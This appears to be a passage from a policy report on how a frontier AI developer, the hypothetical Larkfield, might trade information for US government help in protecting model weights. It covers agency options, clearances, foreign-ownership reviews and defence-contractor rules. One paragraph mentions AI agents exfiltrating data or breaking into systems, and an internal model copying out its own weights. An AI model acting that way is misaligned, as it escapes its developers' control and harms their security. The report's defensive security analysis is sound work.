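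Government vetting would add checks against government records. In the simplest arrangement, Larkfield sends an agency a list of names, and the agency reports any concern. This could be very useful against applicants who use false identities, because a government can compare an applicant's passport and history with its own records. Constantin quotes Anthropic telling investors before its stock market listing that people "seeking employment under false identities" have targeted it and that it expects more of them. In return for the checks, the agency gets a list of the key people at Larkfield, with their nationalities and family ties. If the agency reports a concern but will not explain it, Larkfield has to decide whether to move or dismiss an engineer on evidence that neither Larkfield nor the engineer can see.

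The memorandum limits joint research to security work "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". Work on several of the gaps described in the previous section could qualify, such as developing a tamper-proof module that runs a model without releasing its weights, or reliable encryption for links between distant data centres. A rich developer can pay for some of this, and chip makers would have to do much of it in any case, but government laboratories can contribute partly classified knowledge of tampering and stray radio signals. Larkfield would have to explain how its machines move weights, but the researchers could test their designs on a dummy file of the same size. The drawback for Larkfield may come at the end of the project, because an agency that classifies the results can restrict who uses them and whether Larkfield may tell its suppliers about them.

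Government help with securing data centres could range from advice on fences to checks for hidden transmitters. Developers can buy guards, cameras and shielded rooms themselves, but mostly not the power to use force. US law generally stops private companies from jamming or shooting down a drone over their own roof. To help, an agency would need floor plans, details of the power supply and a list of contractors with access. Many developers rent their computing power, so the data centre's owner would also have to agree, and other tenants might object to government inspectors.

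The remaining part of the offer is technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". The NSA already provides some free security services to companies that supply the armed forces, and AI developers could get something similar without becoming defence suppliers. Commercial firms sell close equivalents, so the main attractions are the price and the agency's own lists of hostile addresses. These services monitor a company's connections to the outside world, so the provider inevitably sees some of that traffic.

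If Larkfield wants to reveal as little as possible for the protection it gets, it should start with intelligence about attackers, which it cannot buy and can get by giving fairly little in return. The red-team exercise is the worst option by this measure, because it exposes the defences in detail and private teams can do most of it.

### What the agencies have announced since the deadline

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. There appears to be no public announcement of a partnership under section 4(c), even one that leaves the company unnamed.

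On October 20 the NSA's AI security centre, CAISI, the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA and others published guidance containing ten practices for dealing with "control incidents", in which AI agents do something with real effects that the user did not intend. The NSA's announcement gives examples such as agents moving sensitive data out of a system or breaking into one. The guidance is relevant to weights because an AI model inside a company could copy them out. But the guidance is available to anyone and gives no developer individual help, and the announcement does not connect it with the memorandum.

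The NSA was also restructuring. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, announced the plan in early September and allowed 30 days to carry it out, so the work fell in the last month before the deadline. The plan aims to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. Officials told Matishak that the agency's leaders knew it would "break things", and that the new centres should be fully working by January 2027. A delay in the partnerships would be unsurprising in these conditions.

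The lack of public reports does not prove that nothing has happened. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke of "a lot of conversations" with frontier developers, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), though he was talking about access to models at least as much as about guarding them. Intelligence agencies often keep their partners' names secret, and a developer might want that too, since foreign customers could be put off. However, a developer cannot plan around help that may or may not exist. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the memorandum as directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. That is a fair account of its purpose, but the memorandum orders agencies to develop partnerships, and an agency could comply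 by holding a few meetings and setting up a mailing list.

### Choosing between the agencies

Under section 4(c), the NSA does its part through the AI Security Center, which it set up in 2023 and has since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. "Super intelligence" is the agency's current term for AI. The centre's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines its subject as protecting training data, models and their abilities from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage", which includes the theft of weights. The centre's stated purpose is narrower: to promote secure AI within national security systems and among defence suppliers. That leaves out a developer that sells nothing to the armed forces. The memorandum widens the centre's job, but Larkfield should check that the centre has the staff and money for the extra work.

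The NSA probably knows more about foreign hackers than any other American agency, and the centre promises "intel-driven" cooperation. But the centre's future is less secure. It belongs to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's main point of contact with companies, and Matishak's sources could not say how the reorganisation would affect that body. A developer might spend a year building trust with an office that is then moved or closed.

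The FBI is the natural partner against human spies inside the United States because it investigates them and can arrest them. It also has less use for a frontier model than the NSA does. Section 4(c) does not name the FBI, although the president addressed the memorandum to its director, among other officials. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July, former officials complained that counterintelligence had not kept up with China's interest in AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) contrasts AI, which then had no dedicated counterintelligence framework, with quantum computing, where presidential orders gave the FBI and intelligence agencies specific work in protecting research.

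The bureau is also short of people for the job. NPR's *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026) traces the cuts to the administration's focus on violent crime and immigration, which left other priorities understaffed. Former agents can earn up to half a million dollars at the companies they used to advise, and Ma cites a former Secret Service agent who told Reuters that demand for such people exceeds supply. The developers may therefore be taking staff from the agencies whose help they want. The FBI is also a police force, so if Larkfield calls agents in about a suspected thief, it may lose control over when the case becomes public, and the agents may notice something else they want to investigate.

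The Energy Department has the most relevant experience in securing buildings and hardware. It runs some of the world's largest supercomputers and the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, and it has long had to protect both from spies. It has also offered land at several of its sites for private AI data centres. A developer that builds on such a site gets a guarded perimeter, but the government becomes its landlord. A later dispute between them could therefore affect the developer's access to its own machines. The department also uses AI itself. The same memorandum tells it to develop national security uses of AI, partly with companies, through its Genesis Mission, a programme for applying AI to science.

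CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and has no spies or police powers. It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it already tests models under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It is the most comfortable choice for a company that dislikes dealing with intelligence agencies, and its work on data-centre standards could help anyone designing a secure site.

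But CAISI has no part in section 4(c) and collects no intelligence on attackers, and the memorandum is not even addressed to the Commerce Secretary. CAISI also has far fewer technical staff and much less computing power than the companies whose models it tests, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji told ABC 17 News. Its standing within the government looks uncertain. In May, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were reportedly at odds over who should evaluate models (Nextgov/FCW, *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, 2026). In June, a senator wrote about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If those reports are right, developers cannot count on CAISI to remain as open as it has been, either.

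A company that picks the least threatening agency may get less privacy than it expects. Section 4(c) requires the agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies when practicable. This should spare Larkfield from explaining its network four times, but what it tells the Energy Department may also reach the NSA unless their agreement forbids it.

### The conflict in the NSA's two missions

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones. One agency does both jobs because they need the same skills, but they can call for opposite decisions. When its experts find a flaw in widely used software, they can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to spy. The best-known example is EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the underlying flaw, leaving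 every American company running Windows exposed to anyone else who found the flaw.

A frontier model raises this conflict in several ways. The NSA may want to use the model for hacking. It may also want the flaws that the model finds in other people's software, which the developer would normally report for repair. By helping to guard the model, the NSA learns where the developer's network is weak, and that network will share some equipment with foreign networks the NSA wants to enter. The NSA may also know of a plot against Larkfield but withhold the warning to protect a valuable source.

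Kosiba told a conference in August that the NSA was seeking "all the models" and intended to use them. Defense One's account notes that "access" could range from using a company's ordinary service to running a copy on government machines. It also repeats a *New York Times* report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally, both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Many in Congress would think it negligent not to use the models in these ways. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access to models that could be used for hacking and defence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

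Kosiba responded to these worries by saying that, whatever the models produce, a human will "double-, triple-check" that the agency is complying with surveillance law and its own rules. That addresses whether the NSA might use AI to spy on Americans unlawfully, but a developer wants to know whether the people who examine its defences will share what they learn with the people who break into networks, which might be perfectly legal.

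The agency also answers that its help is valuable because it both spies and defends. On its page, the security centre promises a "hacker mindset" in defence and stresses the agency's insight into threats. This is a better argument, because an agency that did no spying would have no intercepted messages to warn Larkfield about. A developer that insists on a purely defensive partner will therefore get a less informed one. But this is only a reason to accept the conflict between the two roles, and it does nothing to limit that conflict.

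The US government decides whether to disclose newly found software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Officials from several agencies, not the NSA alone, weigh the benefit of keeping a flaw secret against the harm of leaving it unpatched. But the rules do not cover badly configured systems, which are a large part of what a red team finds, and they were not written with a company's model weights in mind.

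The NSA once helped write a public standard for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on. Documents leaked in 2013 strongly suggested a hidden weakness that the agency could exploit, and NIST withdrew the method the following year. The companies that had adopted it thought they were following security advice. This is one case from more than a decade ago, and the NSA has given a great deal of sound advice before and since. But it shows that the agency has been willing to use its position of trust in this way, so Larkfield should have its own experts check any design or component the agency recommends.

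However, the NSA and the developer have mostly the same interests regarding the weights themselves. The agency would lose heavily if China stole a model that it uses for its own operations, and it has little reason to steal a model that it can get by asking. They are more likely to disagree over where the copies are kept. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 for a time in 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. After that experience, the agency will prefer a copy on its own machines. This would make it less dependent on the company, but each additional copy is another that could be stolen, and the developer cannot check the security of the machines that hold it.

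The reorganisation might slightly separate the NSA's offensive and defensive missions. It creates separate centres for cybersecurity, AI and global intelligence, and Matishak expects the agency's elite hacking group to join the global intelligence centre. Previous leaders merged offence and defence about ten years ago, which many current and former officials regard as a failure. But all the centres will report to Rudd, who also commands the military's hacking force and, under the June 2 executive order, decides which models have crossed the threshold for extra government scrutiny. These roles give him reasons besides protection to take an interest in the model of a developer that accepts the NSA's help.

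### How well governments keep their own secrets

The case for government help assumes that governments are good at this, and the record is mixed.

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen the background-investigation records of 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed China. The files included the long forms on which applicants for clearances list their relatives, debts, foreign contacts and past drug use. Government help with vetting carries a similar risk, because it could create such a form for an engineer at Larkfield who had none before, and a foreign service trying to recruit that engineer would find it very useful. The government has since changed how it stores these records, so the theft is not a good measure of today's defences, but the people whose forms were stolen cannot change their relatives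 or fingerprints.

The NSA and the CIA have both lost collections of hacking tools, which resemble model weights more closely because a thief can copy and use them immediately. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's tools, including EternalBlue. North Korean hackers built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that spread around the world in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's tools, and a court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of stealing them.

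An internal CIA review of that case, part of which became public in 2020, suggests that secrecy does not by itself make an agency secure. Staff shared administrator passwords, the most sensitive tools were not separated from one another, and nobody monitored users' activity on the network. The reviewers estimated that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes was stolen. The lower figure is smaller than a compressed copy of Larkfield's one-terabyte model, but the upper one is 34 times the size of the full model. The reviewers also concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks. RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and disgruntled employees, would rule out most of these security lapses.

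Physical protection has also failed. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Energy Department's Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores weapons-grade uranium. They did not get inside and were not trying to steal anything.

In June 2026 a remark by Senator Mark Warner raised the newer question of whether a model like Mythos could get into classified systems. Others have cast doubt on the remark, and it deserves little weight unless an agency publishes test results. The reported use of Mythos to test military networks suggests that officials take the possibility seriously, but it is not evidence that Mythos succeeded.

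These cases probably make governments look worse than they are, because the public hears mostly about their failures and because intelligence agencies attract the most determined attackers in the world. A fair comparison would require knowing how often an agency and a company fail against the same attacker, and nobody has published such a figure. Still, the cases undermine any assumption that a secret becomes safe when a government takes charge of it. The CIA lost its tools through ordinary carelessness about insiders, and a careful company can do better.

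Under section 4(c) the weights would normally stay with the developer, so the government's record matters mainly for the staff lists, red-team reports and data centre plans that Larkfield hands over. Larkfield can reduce this risk fairly easily by letting officials read the most sensitive documents on its premises without taking copies away.

### Britain and China

Britain divides the work among three bodies. The National Cyber Security Centre advises companies on hacking. It is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, which, like the NSA, both protects networks and hacks foreign ones. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic security service MI5, advises on buildings and on staff who might be spies. The AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests models, much as CAISI does. A developer in London can therefore discuss its models with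 the AI Security Institute and its staff with the National Protective Security Authority, neither of which hacks foreign networks.

The help is largely advice, which a company may ignore, and much of it is free to read. GCHQ has published an account of how it decides whether to reveal a software flaw. But British ministers also have strong powers to compel companies. In early 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British customers, after the government reportedly ordered it in secret to provide a way to access the encrypted data. That order had nothing to do with AI or security advice, but a friendly relationship with one part of a government does not bind the rest of it. A developer would be just as exposed to such an order if it had never spoken to the National Cyber Security Centre.

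AI developers in China have little choice about state protection. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. The following month, *The Information* reported that some employees of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had to hand in their passports and could not travel abroad freely. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how far DeepSeek was acting by choice. Chinese law also requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work.

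China's reported restrictions on foreign travel by AI researchers make some sense as security. Methods leak easily through people, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found, and a researcher who never leaves the country is harder for a foreign intelligence service to approach. But researchers miss conferences and contact with foreign colleagues, and some of the best may prefer to work elsewhere while they still can. If the reports are accurate, the Chinese government imposes these rules unilaterally. An American developer could adopt a milder version on its own, for instance by sending staff abroad with empty laptops.

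## Clearances for staff, sites and owners

Classified warnings are the help that a developer can least easily get elsewhere, and US officials can normally share them only with people who hold clearances. A personnel clearance is the government's decision, after investigating a person, that the person may see classified information. A facility clearance is a similar decision about a company, and it depends more on who owns and runs the company than on its buildings. Both are meant to protect the government's secrets and do little directly to protect a developer's weights. A developer that mainly wants warnings should therefore try to clear a handful of security staff and leave its researchers out.

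### How a company gets a facility clearance

The rules for cleared companies are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the US federal regulations, online as eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, applies them to most contractors. DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

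A company cannot apply for its own clearance. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires that a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsor the company, and that the company need classified access for a legitimate government purpose. According to Cooley GO's law-firm guide, *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, this need arises when a company wins, or in some cases pursues, a contract that involves classified information.

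This is a problem for Larkfield, which wants classified information to protect itself and may have nothing classified to sell. The rule allows sponsorship during a "contracting or agreement life cycle", so an agency could probably sponsor Larkfield under a partnership agreement of the kind that NSPM-11 offers, though there is no public example of this yet. If the agencies insist on a classified contract, Larkfield will have to sell them something before it can get the warnings, and whatever it concedes in that sale will be part of what it gives up for protection.

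Two narrower routes might avoid this. An agency can request a limited clearance for "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance", which would suit a series of threat briefings. The agency must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk, and the clearance is valid only with that agency. The Department of Homeland Security runs a separate programme for sharing secrets with companies that operate critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Information technology is one of the official infrastructure sectors, so a developer has a reasonable case for joining.

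Jones writes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, an article for a job board, that once DCSA accepts a sponsor's request, the company has 20 days to send its ownership documents and forms, and 45 days to submit its managers' fingerprints and requests for investigation. Jones cites DCSA figures showing that the agency returns 67% of the 1,500 to 1,700 packages it handles each year because they are incomplete. A common mistake is to send a chart of the company's staff instead of one showing the companies and people that own it.

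The company must exist under US law and be located in the United States, so Google DeepMind's London offices could not qualify, although Google's American companies can. The company must also have cleared people in three posts: a senior manager, a facility security officer and an official in charge of the insider-threat programme. The last two must be US citizens, and one person can hold more than one post. DCSA decides which other directors and managers need clearances, and the board can formally exclude the rest by resolving that they will not see classified information. Jones notes that an investor with power over important decisions can also count as a key manager.

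The insider-threat programme is meant to catch employees who might misuse their access. The company pools warning signs from its personnel, security and computer departments, trains its staff, and monitors the systems that hold secrets. A developer that takes weight security seriously will already do most of this. The main change is that it must also report to the government any suspicious contacts and any damaging information about cleared employees. Larkfield, for example, would have to report a cleared engineer who was arrested or fell deep into debt.

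### Rooms for government secrets

A company needs a separate approval, beyond its facility clearance, to keep classified material on its premises, and many never seek it. According to GAO, about 5,000 cleared facilities, 40% of the total, hold no classified material, and their staff read it at government sites or other contractors' offices. Larkfield could do the same by sending its security staff to a government building to read warnings.

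An AI developer would face a long wait for approval of its own room for the most sensitive intelligence. In March 2026 industry representatives complained to a government advisory committee that approval takes 12 to 18 months, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). They also welcomed a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities use a service provider's classified systems without building their own cleared facility.

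The SL5 draft proposes building weight enclaves to the rules for rooms that hold government secrets. Larkfield can get this physical protection without government approval or inspections, because it needs approval only if it will keep government secrets inside.

### How long it takes and what it costs

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Company's documents and forms | 20 days | DCSA deadline |
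| Managers' fingerprints and investigation requests | 45 days | DCSA deadline |
| Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 197 days | Average |
| Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 243 days | Average |
| Review of foreign ownership and agreement on a remedy | 40 weeks or more | Industry interviews |
| Approval of a room for the most sensitive intelligence | 12 to 18 months | Industry complaint |

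The two averages are DCSA figures that ClearanceJobs, a trade site, reported from a later meeting of the same committee. The 243 days consist of 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much lower numbers, 60 days for Top Secret cases and 40 for Secret ones, but these cover only the investigation and only the fastest 90% of cases. GAO has also found that the government's data on clearance times are not reliable enough for proper oversight. Larkfield should plan around the averages and expect longer waits for people with many foreign ties.

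DCSA gives no estimate for a whole facility clearance. If Larkfield's managers need Top Secret clearances, use all 45 days, and their cases then take the average time, they will wait about 268 days (nearly nine months) from the acceptance of the sponsor's request. A room or a foreign ownership problem could extend this to two years. A developer that starts the process only when it has a model worth stealing may therefore not get its first classified briefing until free models have caught up. DCSA can grant a temporary clearance sooner, at its sole discretion.

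Waiting for clearances does less harm to an AI developer than to a weapons maker, whose new engineers may be unable to start the work they were hired for. Larkfield's weights are not classified, so its engineers can keep using them while the government investigates. Larkfield loses this advantage if it requires a clearance for everyone who handles the weights.

The company pays no fee. *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, another job-board article, puts the fiscal 2026 charge for a Top Secret-level investigation at $5,890 or $6,240, which the government pays. Larkfield would pay for lawyers, a security officer, perhaps outside directors, and a shielded room if it wants one. These costs vary so much with a company's ownership and plans that an average would mean little.

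### What employees give up

Applicants fill in the SF-86, a long form that asks about their finances, relatives, arrests, foreign contacts and travel, and ten years of homes and jobs. Hackers stole data from these forms in 2015, and a new questionnaire is now replacing the SF-86. Investigators check the answers and may interview friends, neighbours and former colleagues. Using cannabis is legal in California but can still disqualify an applicant, because federal law controls the drug.

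According to ISOO, the director of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told the committee that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That figure is less reassuring for AI researchers than it looks, because most of the people it covers chose careers in defence and knew what the government would ask, and people who expected to fail probably never applied.

The government used to repeat the full investigation of clearance holders every five years or so, but it now runs continuous automated checks of their criminal, financial and other records. ClearanceJobs reports about 984,000 enrolments from industry in these checks. An alert can take a long time to resolve, and until then the person may be unable to move to a new classified project, even if the alert turns out to be trivial.

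Cleared employees must also report their own private trips abroad before leaving, and any close, continuing relationships with foreigners. People with Top Secret access must report an unusual gain of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance. For a researcher with a foreign partner and colleagues in several countries, this could mean a good deal of paperwork and some loss of privacy.

The secrecy agreement that every clearance holder signs lasts for life. Signatories must check first if they are unsure whether something is classified, but they do not normally have to submit everything they write. A separate agreement for the most sensitive intelligence requires signatories, also for life, to let the government review anything they write that touches on that intelligence or the activities that produce it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a book by Frank Snepp,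 a former CIA officer who had broken his own agreement to submit his writing. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets.

This could cause problems for a researcher who publishes on protecting AI models. After a briefing on a foreign service's secret methods, the researcher might independently think of a defence against them, but would have to wait to publish it until officials decided whether the idea came from the briefing. Larkfield can avoid most such cases by sending security staff who rarely publish to the briefings.

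The company can ask DCSA to end its clearance and hand back any classified material, but employees who have seen classified information must still keep it secret after the company's arrangement with the government ends.

The government can also end the arrangement, sometimes for reasons unrelated to security. Contractors' employees ordinarily have the right to a hearing before they lose a clearance, which gives them some protection. ISOO reports that the appeals office reviewed 1,024 statements of the government's reasons over the previous year and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered clearances suspended at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted the president's claims about the 2020 election. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and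 that it expected no material effect on its business. The order is strong evidence that a government can use clearances to punish a company, and the small effect SentinelOne expected is a good argument for holding few clearances.

### Researchers who are not citizens

Only US citizens can hold a full clearance. Naturalised citizens are eligible, even if they have a second nationality, but permanent residents are not, however long they have lived in the country.

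There is no good public figure for how many people at the frontier developers are non-citizens. People often quote figures on foreign-born researchers instead, but these do not show how many could not get a clearance. The best-known figure, from the think tank MacroPolo, is based on where researchers took their first degree rather than on where they were born. It covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. About 63% had therefore first studied abroad, but the study did not record how many had since become citizens. It also included university researchers, who may differ from those at frontier developers. The National Science Foundation's surveys do record birthplace, and show that more than half of the people with doctorates who work in computing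 and mathematics in the United States were born abroad.

If 600 of Larkfield's 1,000 researchers were born abroad and half of those have become citizens, 300 researchers cannot get a clearance. If only a quarter have become citizens, 450 cannot. In either case, Larkfield could not require clearances for all its research without losing or reassigning a large part of its staff, and its rivals would be eager to hire those who left.

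The main exception is the limited access authorisation. An agency can grant one to a non-citizen who has a rare skill that a particular contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available. It goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence information, so it would not let a Canadian security engineer at Larkfield read the warnings that Larkfield wants. A foreigner with a clearance from an allied government can sometimes see secrets that the United States has agreed to share with that government, but the two governments have to arrange the access.

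Citizenship is also not enough to get a clearance. Investigators ask whether a foreign government could put pressure on an applicant through relatives abroad, and a naturalised citizen whose parents live in China has to persuade them that it could not. The concern is reasonable, because threatening families is a known method of recruiting spies. But it puts people at a disadvantage because of where their relatives live, regardless of what they have done themselves, and it affects a great many of the best AI researchers.

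Larkfield cannot simply copy the government's rule. US law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens when hiring unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum, but it dropped the case in 2025. A clearance requirement gives a company a lawful reason to restrict jobs involving government secrets, but it does not obviously cover jobs involving only the company's own weights.

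### Foreign investors and what the government asks of them

DCSA also examines whether foreigners could influence a cleared company, a test known as foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The company fills in a form about its foreign shareholders, directors, lenders, contracts and income. The form has long asked about foreign holdings of 5% or more, but a holding of that size only leads to further questions. GAO notes that the government's stated policy is to allow foreign investment when it is consistent with national security.

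If DCSA finds a problem, the remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has.

| Investor's position | Usual remedy | What the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but cannot choose a director | Board resolution | The board records that the investor will have no access to secrets and no influence over classified work |
| Can choose a director but does not control the company | Security control agreement | At least one independent director, a US citizen with a clearance, joins the board |
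| Effectively controls the company | Special security agreement | Independent directors outnumber the investor's, and access to the most sensitive secrets may need further approval |
| Effectively controls the company, which needs full access to secrets | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens vote the investor's shares, and the investor keeps a say only on matters such as selling or dissolving the company |

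The government approves the independent directors and proxy holders. Every remedy except the board resolution also requires a board security committee and written plans to control visits, electronic communications and services shared with the investor.

The delays can be worse than the remedies. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) found that review and agreement on a remedy commonly take 40 weeks or more, and that final approval of some documents takes years. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, gathered its findings from 105 organisations. It says they reflect the experience of 6,734 companies, but trade councils and security firms with many members or clients account for nearly all the others. Contractors also have an interest in describing the rules as burdensome. The 40-week figure is probably a fair guide to a difficult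 case, but a company that needs only a board resolution may wait much less.

SoftBank, a Japanese company and OpenAI's largest foreign shareholder, said in December 2025 that it owned about 11% of OpenAI, well over the 5% line. It had no seat on OpenAI's board at the time. If it also had no right to choose a director, a board resolution might be enough. But SoftBank also leads the financing of Stargate, the joint venture that builds data centres for OpenAI, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became Stargate's chairman. DCSA would want to know whether financing the data centres could give SoftBank influence over OpenAI that its shareholding does not show.

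Anthropic's documented foreign ownership is simpler. In 2024 a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That was roughly 3% of Anthropic, and the shares reportedly carried no votes. Anthropic later announced investments by state funds from Qatar and Singapore without giving the size of their holdings. A small stake without votes should be easy to deal with, but the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency may look harder at a foreign state than at a foreign pension fund, and may ask whether several funds from one country act together.

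A fast-growing developer could find it harder to keep the form up to date than to resolve concerns about any single shareholder. According to ISOO, industry representatives told the committee that a question about agreements with foreign persons takes companies months of work because it covers so many ordinary commercial deals. They also asked for more than the current 30 days to report significant changes. A developer that sells to companies around the world and raises money twice a year would have something to report most of the time.

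Some companies put their government work into a separate subsidiary with its own board and clearance. Google did something like this in 2022 when it set up Google Public Sector. This works well for selling to the government but badly for protecting weights. If staff at Larkfield's subsidiary learn that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone in the parent company, they may be unable to warn the parent unless someone there also has a clearance.

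A developer can also face foreign ownership checks without seeking classified information. Congress has extended them to many unclassified Pentagon contracts worth over $5 million, though most commercial products are exempt. MITRE found that the Pentagon had still not defined how the threshold would work. Such a check would be a contract term, so Larkfield could avoid it by not making the sale. But to receive classified information, Larkfield would formally need the foreign ownership review for a facility clearance, even if it never sold anything.

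### What a clearance does for the weights

Clearance rules cover information that the government has classified, which normally excludes a private company's weights. DCSA inspects the systems that hold government secrets and has no reason to inspect the network that holds Larkfield's models. A cleared engineer who sold the weights would face prosecution for stealing trade secrets, just as an uncleared engineer would. Foreign ownership remedies likewise keep investors away from government secrets but may not stop them from asking to visit the data centre.

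Clearances protect the weights only indirectly. Cleared staff can receive classified warnings, and the government has checked their past against records that a company cannot see. The effect of these checks is hard to measure, because nobody publishes how many spies they stop, and people who pass can change later. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling its secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and he passed two lie-detector tests after that. His case suggests that monitoring people over time matters more than investigating them once. A developer can do much of this monitoring itself, since it sees every day how its employees use the weights, while the government's automated checks mainly cover their debts, arrests and travel.

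### Clearing a small team and vetting everyone else lightly

The people who need to hear secrets and the people who can reach the weights are mostly different, so Larkfield can treat them differently.

Perhaps ten people at Larkfield would need access to classified information: the three officials the rule requires, the heads of network defence, insider risk, physical security and purchasing, and a few deputies. They would all have to be citizens, but the group need not include any AI researchers. They could read classified warnings at a government site, so Larkfield would not need a secure room of its own. There is some official interest in similar arrangements. MITRE recommended letting companies that do not yet have a sponsor use an existing Pentagon programme to show classified tenders to a small number of experts. That proposal is meant to help companies bid for contracts, but a developer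 could argue that the need for a briefing on an active threat is a better reason to grant access.

A larger group can run code on the weights, work with them directly or copy them. RAND's suggested SL3 limits would cap this group at 170 people. They do not need to hear government secrets, but Larkfield needs to know whether a foreign service has planted or recruited any of them. A clearance would be a poor way to check, because it would exclude the non-citizens among them and impose secrecy duties that serve no purpose.

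American nuclear power plants offer a better model. Before workers can enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort, the operator checks their identity, job history and credit record, has the FBI check their fingerprints, and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors then watch for changes in behaviour. The workers do not need a clearance, and non-citizens can qualify. Britain gives security clearances to some foreigners, usually after several years' residence, though some jobs may still require British nationality. A government can therefore help to vet people for sensitive work without limiting it to citizens.

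An AI version would need a law or an agreement to provide for government name checks, and a way for people to challenge mistakes. Without a way to challenge them, a researcher could lose access to the weights because their name was confused with someone else's, and never learn why. The nuclear rules give workers the right to a review of such decisions. Larkfield could promise the same for any decision it bases on a government check, even if it cannot reveal everything the agency said.

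Light vetting of the larger group and clearances for ten people would probably bring most of the benefit of clearing everyone. But the 20 or so people who can copy the weights would not get a full investigation, which includes interviews and a detailed look at foreign ties. A developer that seriously expects to be the target of a top-priority state operation might also ask for these investigations, at least for those who are citizens and volunteer.

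If members of the small team learn from a secret report that a supplier's equipment is unsafe, they can tell the engineers to remove it but cannot explain why. An engineer who thinks the order is foolish may look for a way round it. Larkfield should ask for an unclassified version of every warning, because most people who have to act on it will not have clearances.

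## Security rules and inspections for defence contractors

Companies that supply the US armed forces have faced a version of Larkfield's choice for about ten years. They follow government security rules and undergo inspections, and the government offers them free help against foreign hackers. Most of these companies never see a state secret. The rules in this section cover sensitive but unclassified information, such as an engineering drawing of a missile part, so they apply whether or not a supplier has a facility clearance. Suppliers accept the rules to win contracts and must follow them even if they turn down the free help.

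### What a supplier agrees to

The main rule is a contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), usually called DFARS 7012 after the Pentagon's purchasing regulations. It applies to computer systems holding unclassified information that a supplier receives or produces for a contract, if the law or government policy protects that information. The Pentagon leaves the clause out of contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products.

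The supplier must protect these systems by meeting the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a document from the US standards agency. They include restricting access to authorised users, requiring a second proof of identity besides a password, keeping logs, escorting visitors and rehearsing the response to a break-in. A well-run technology company would do most of this anyway. The agency published a third revision in May 2024, but the Pentagon still holds suppliers to the second, from 2020, under an exception described in ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*.

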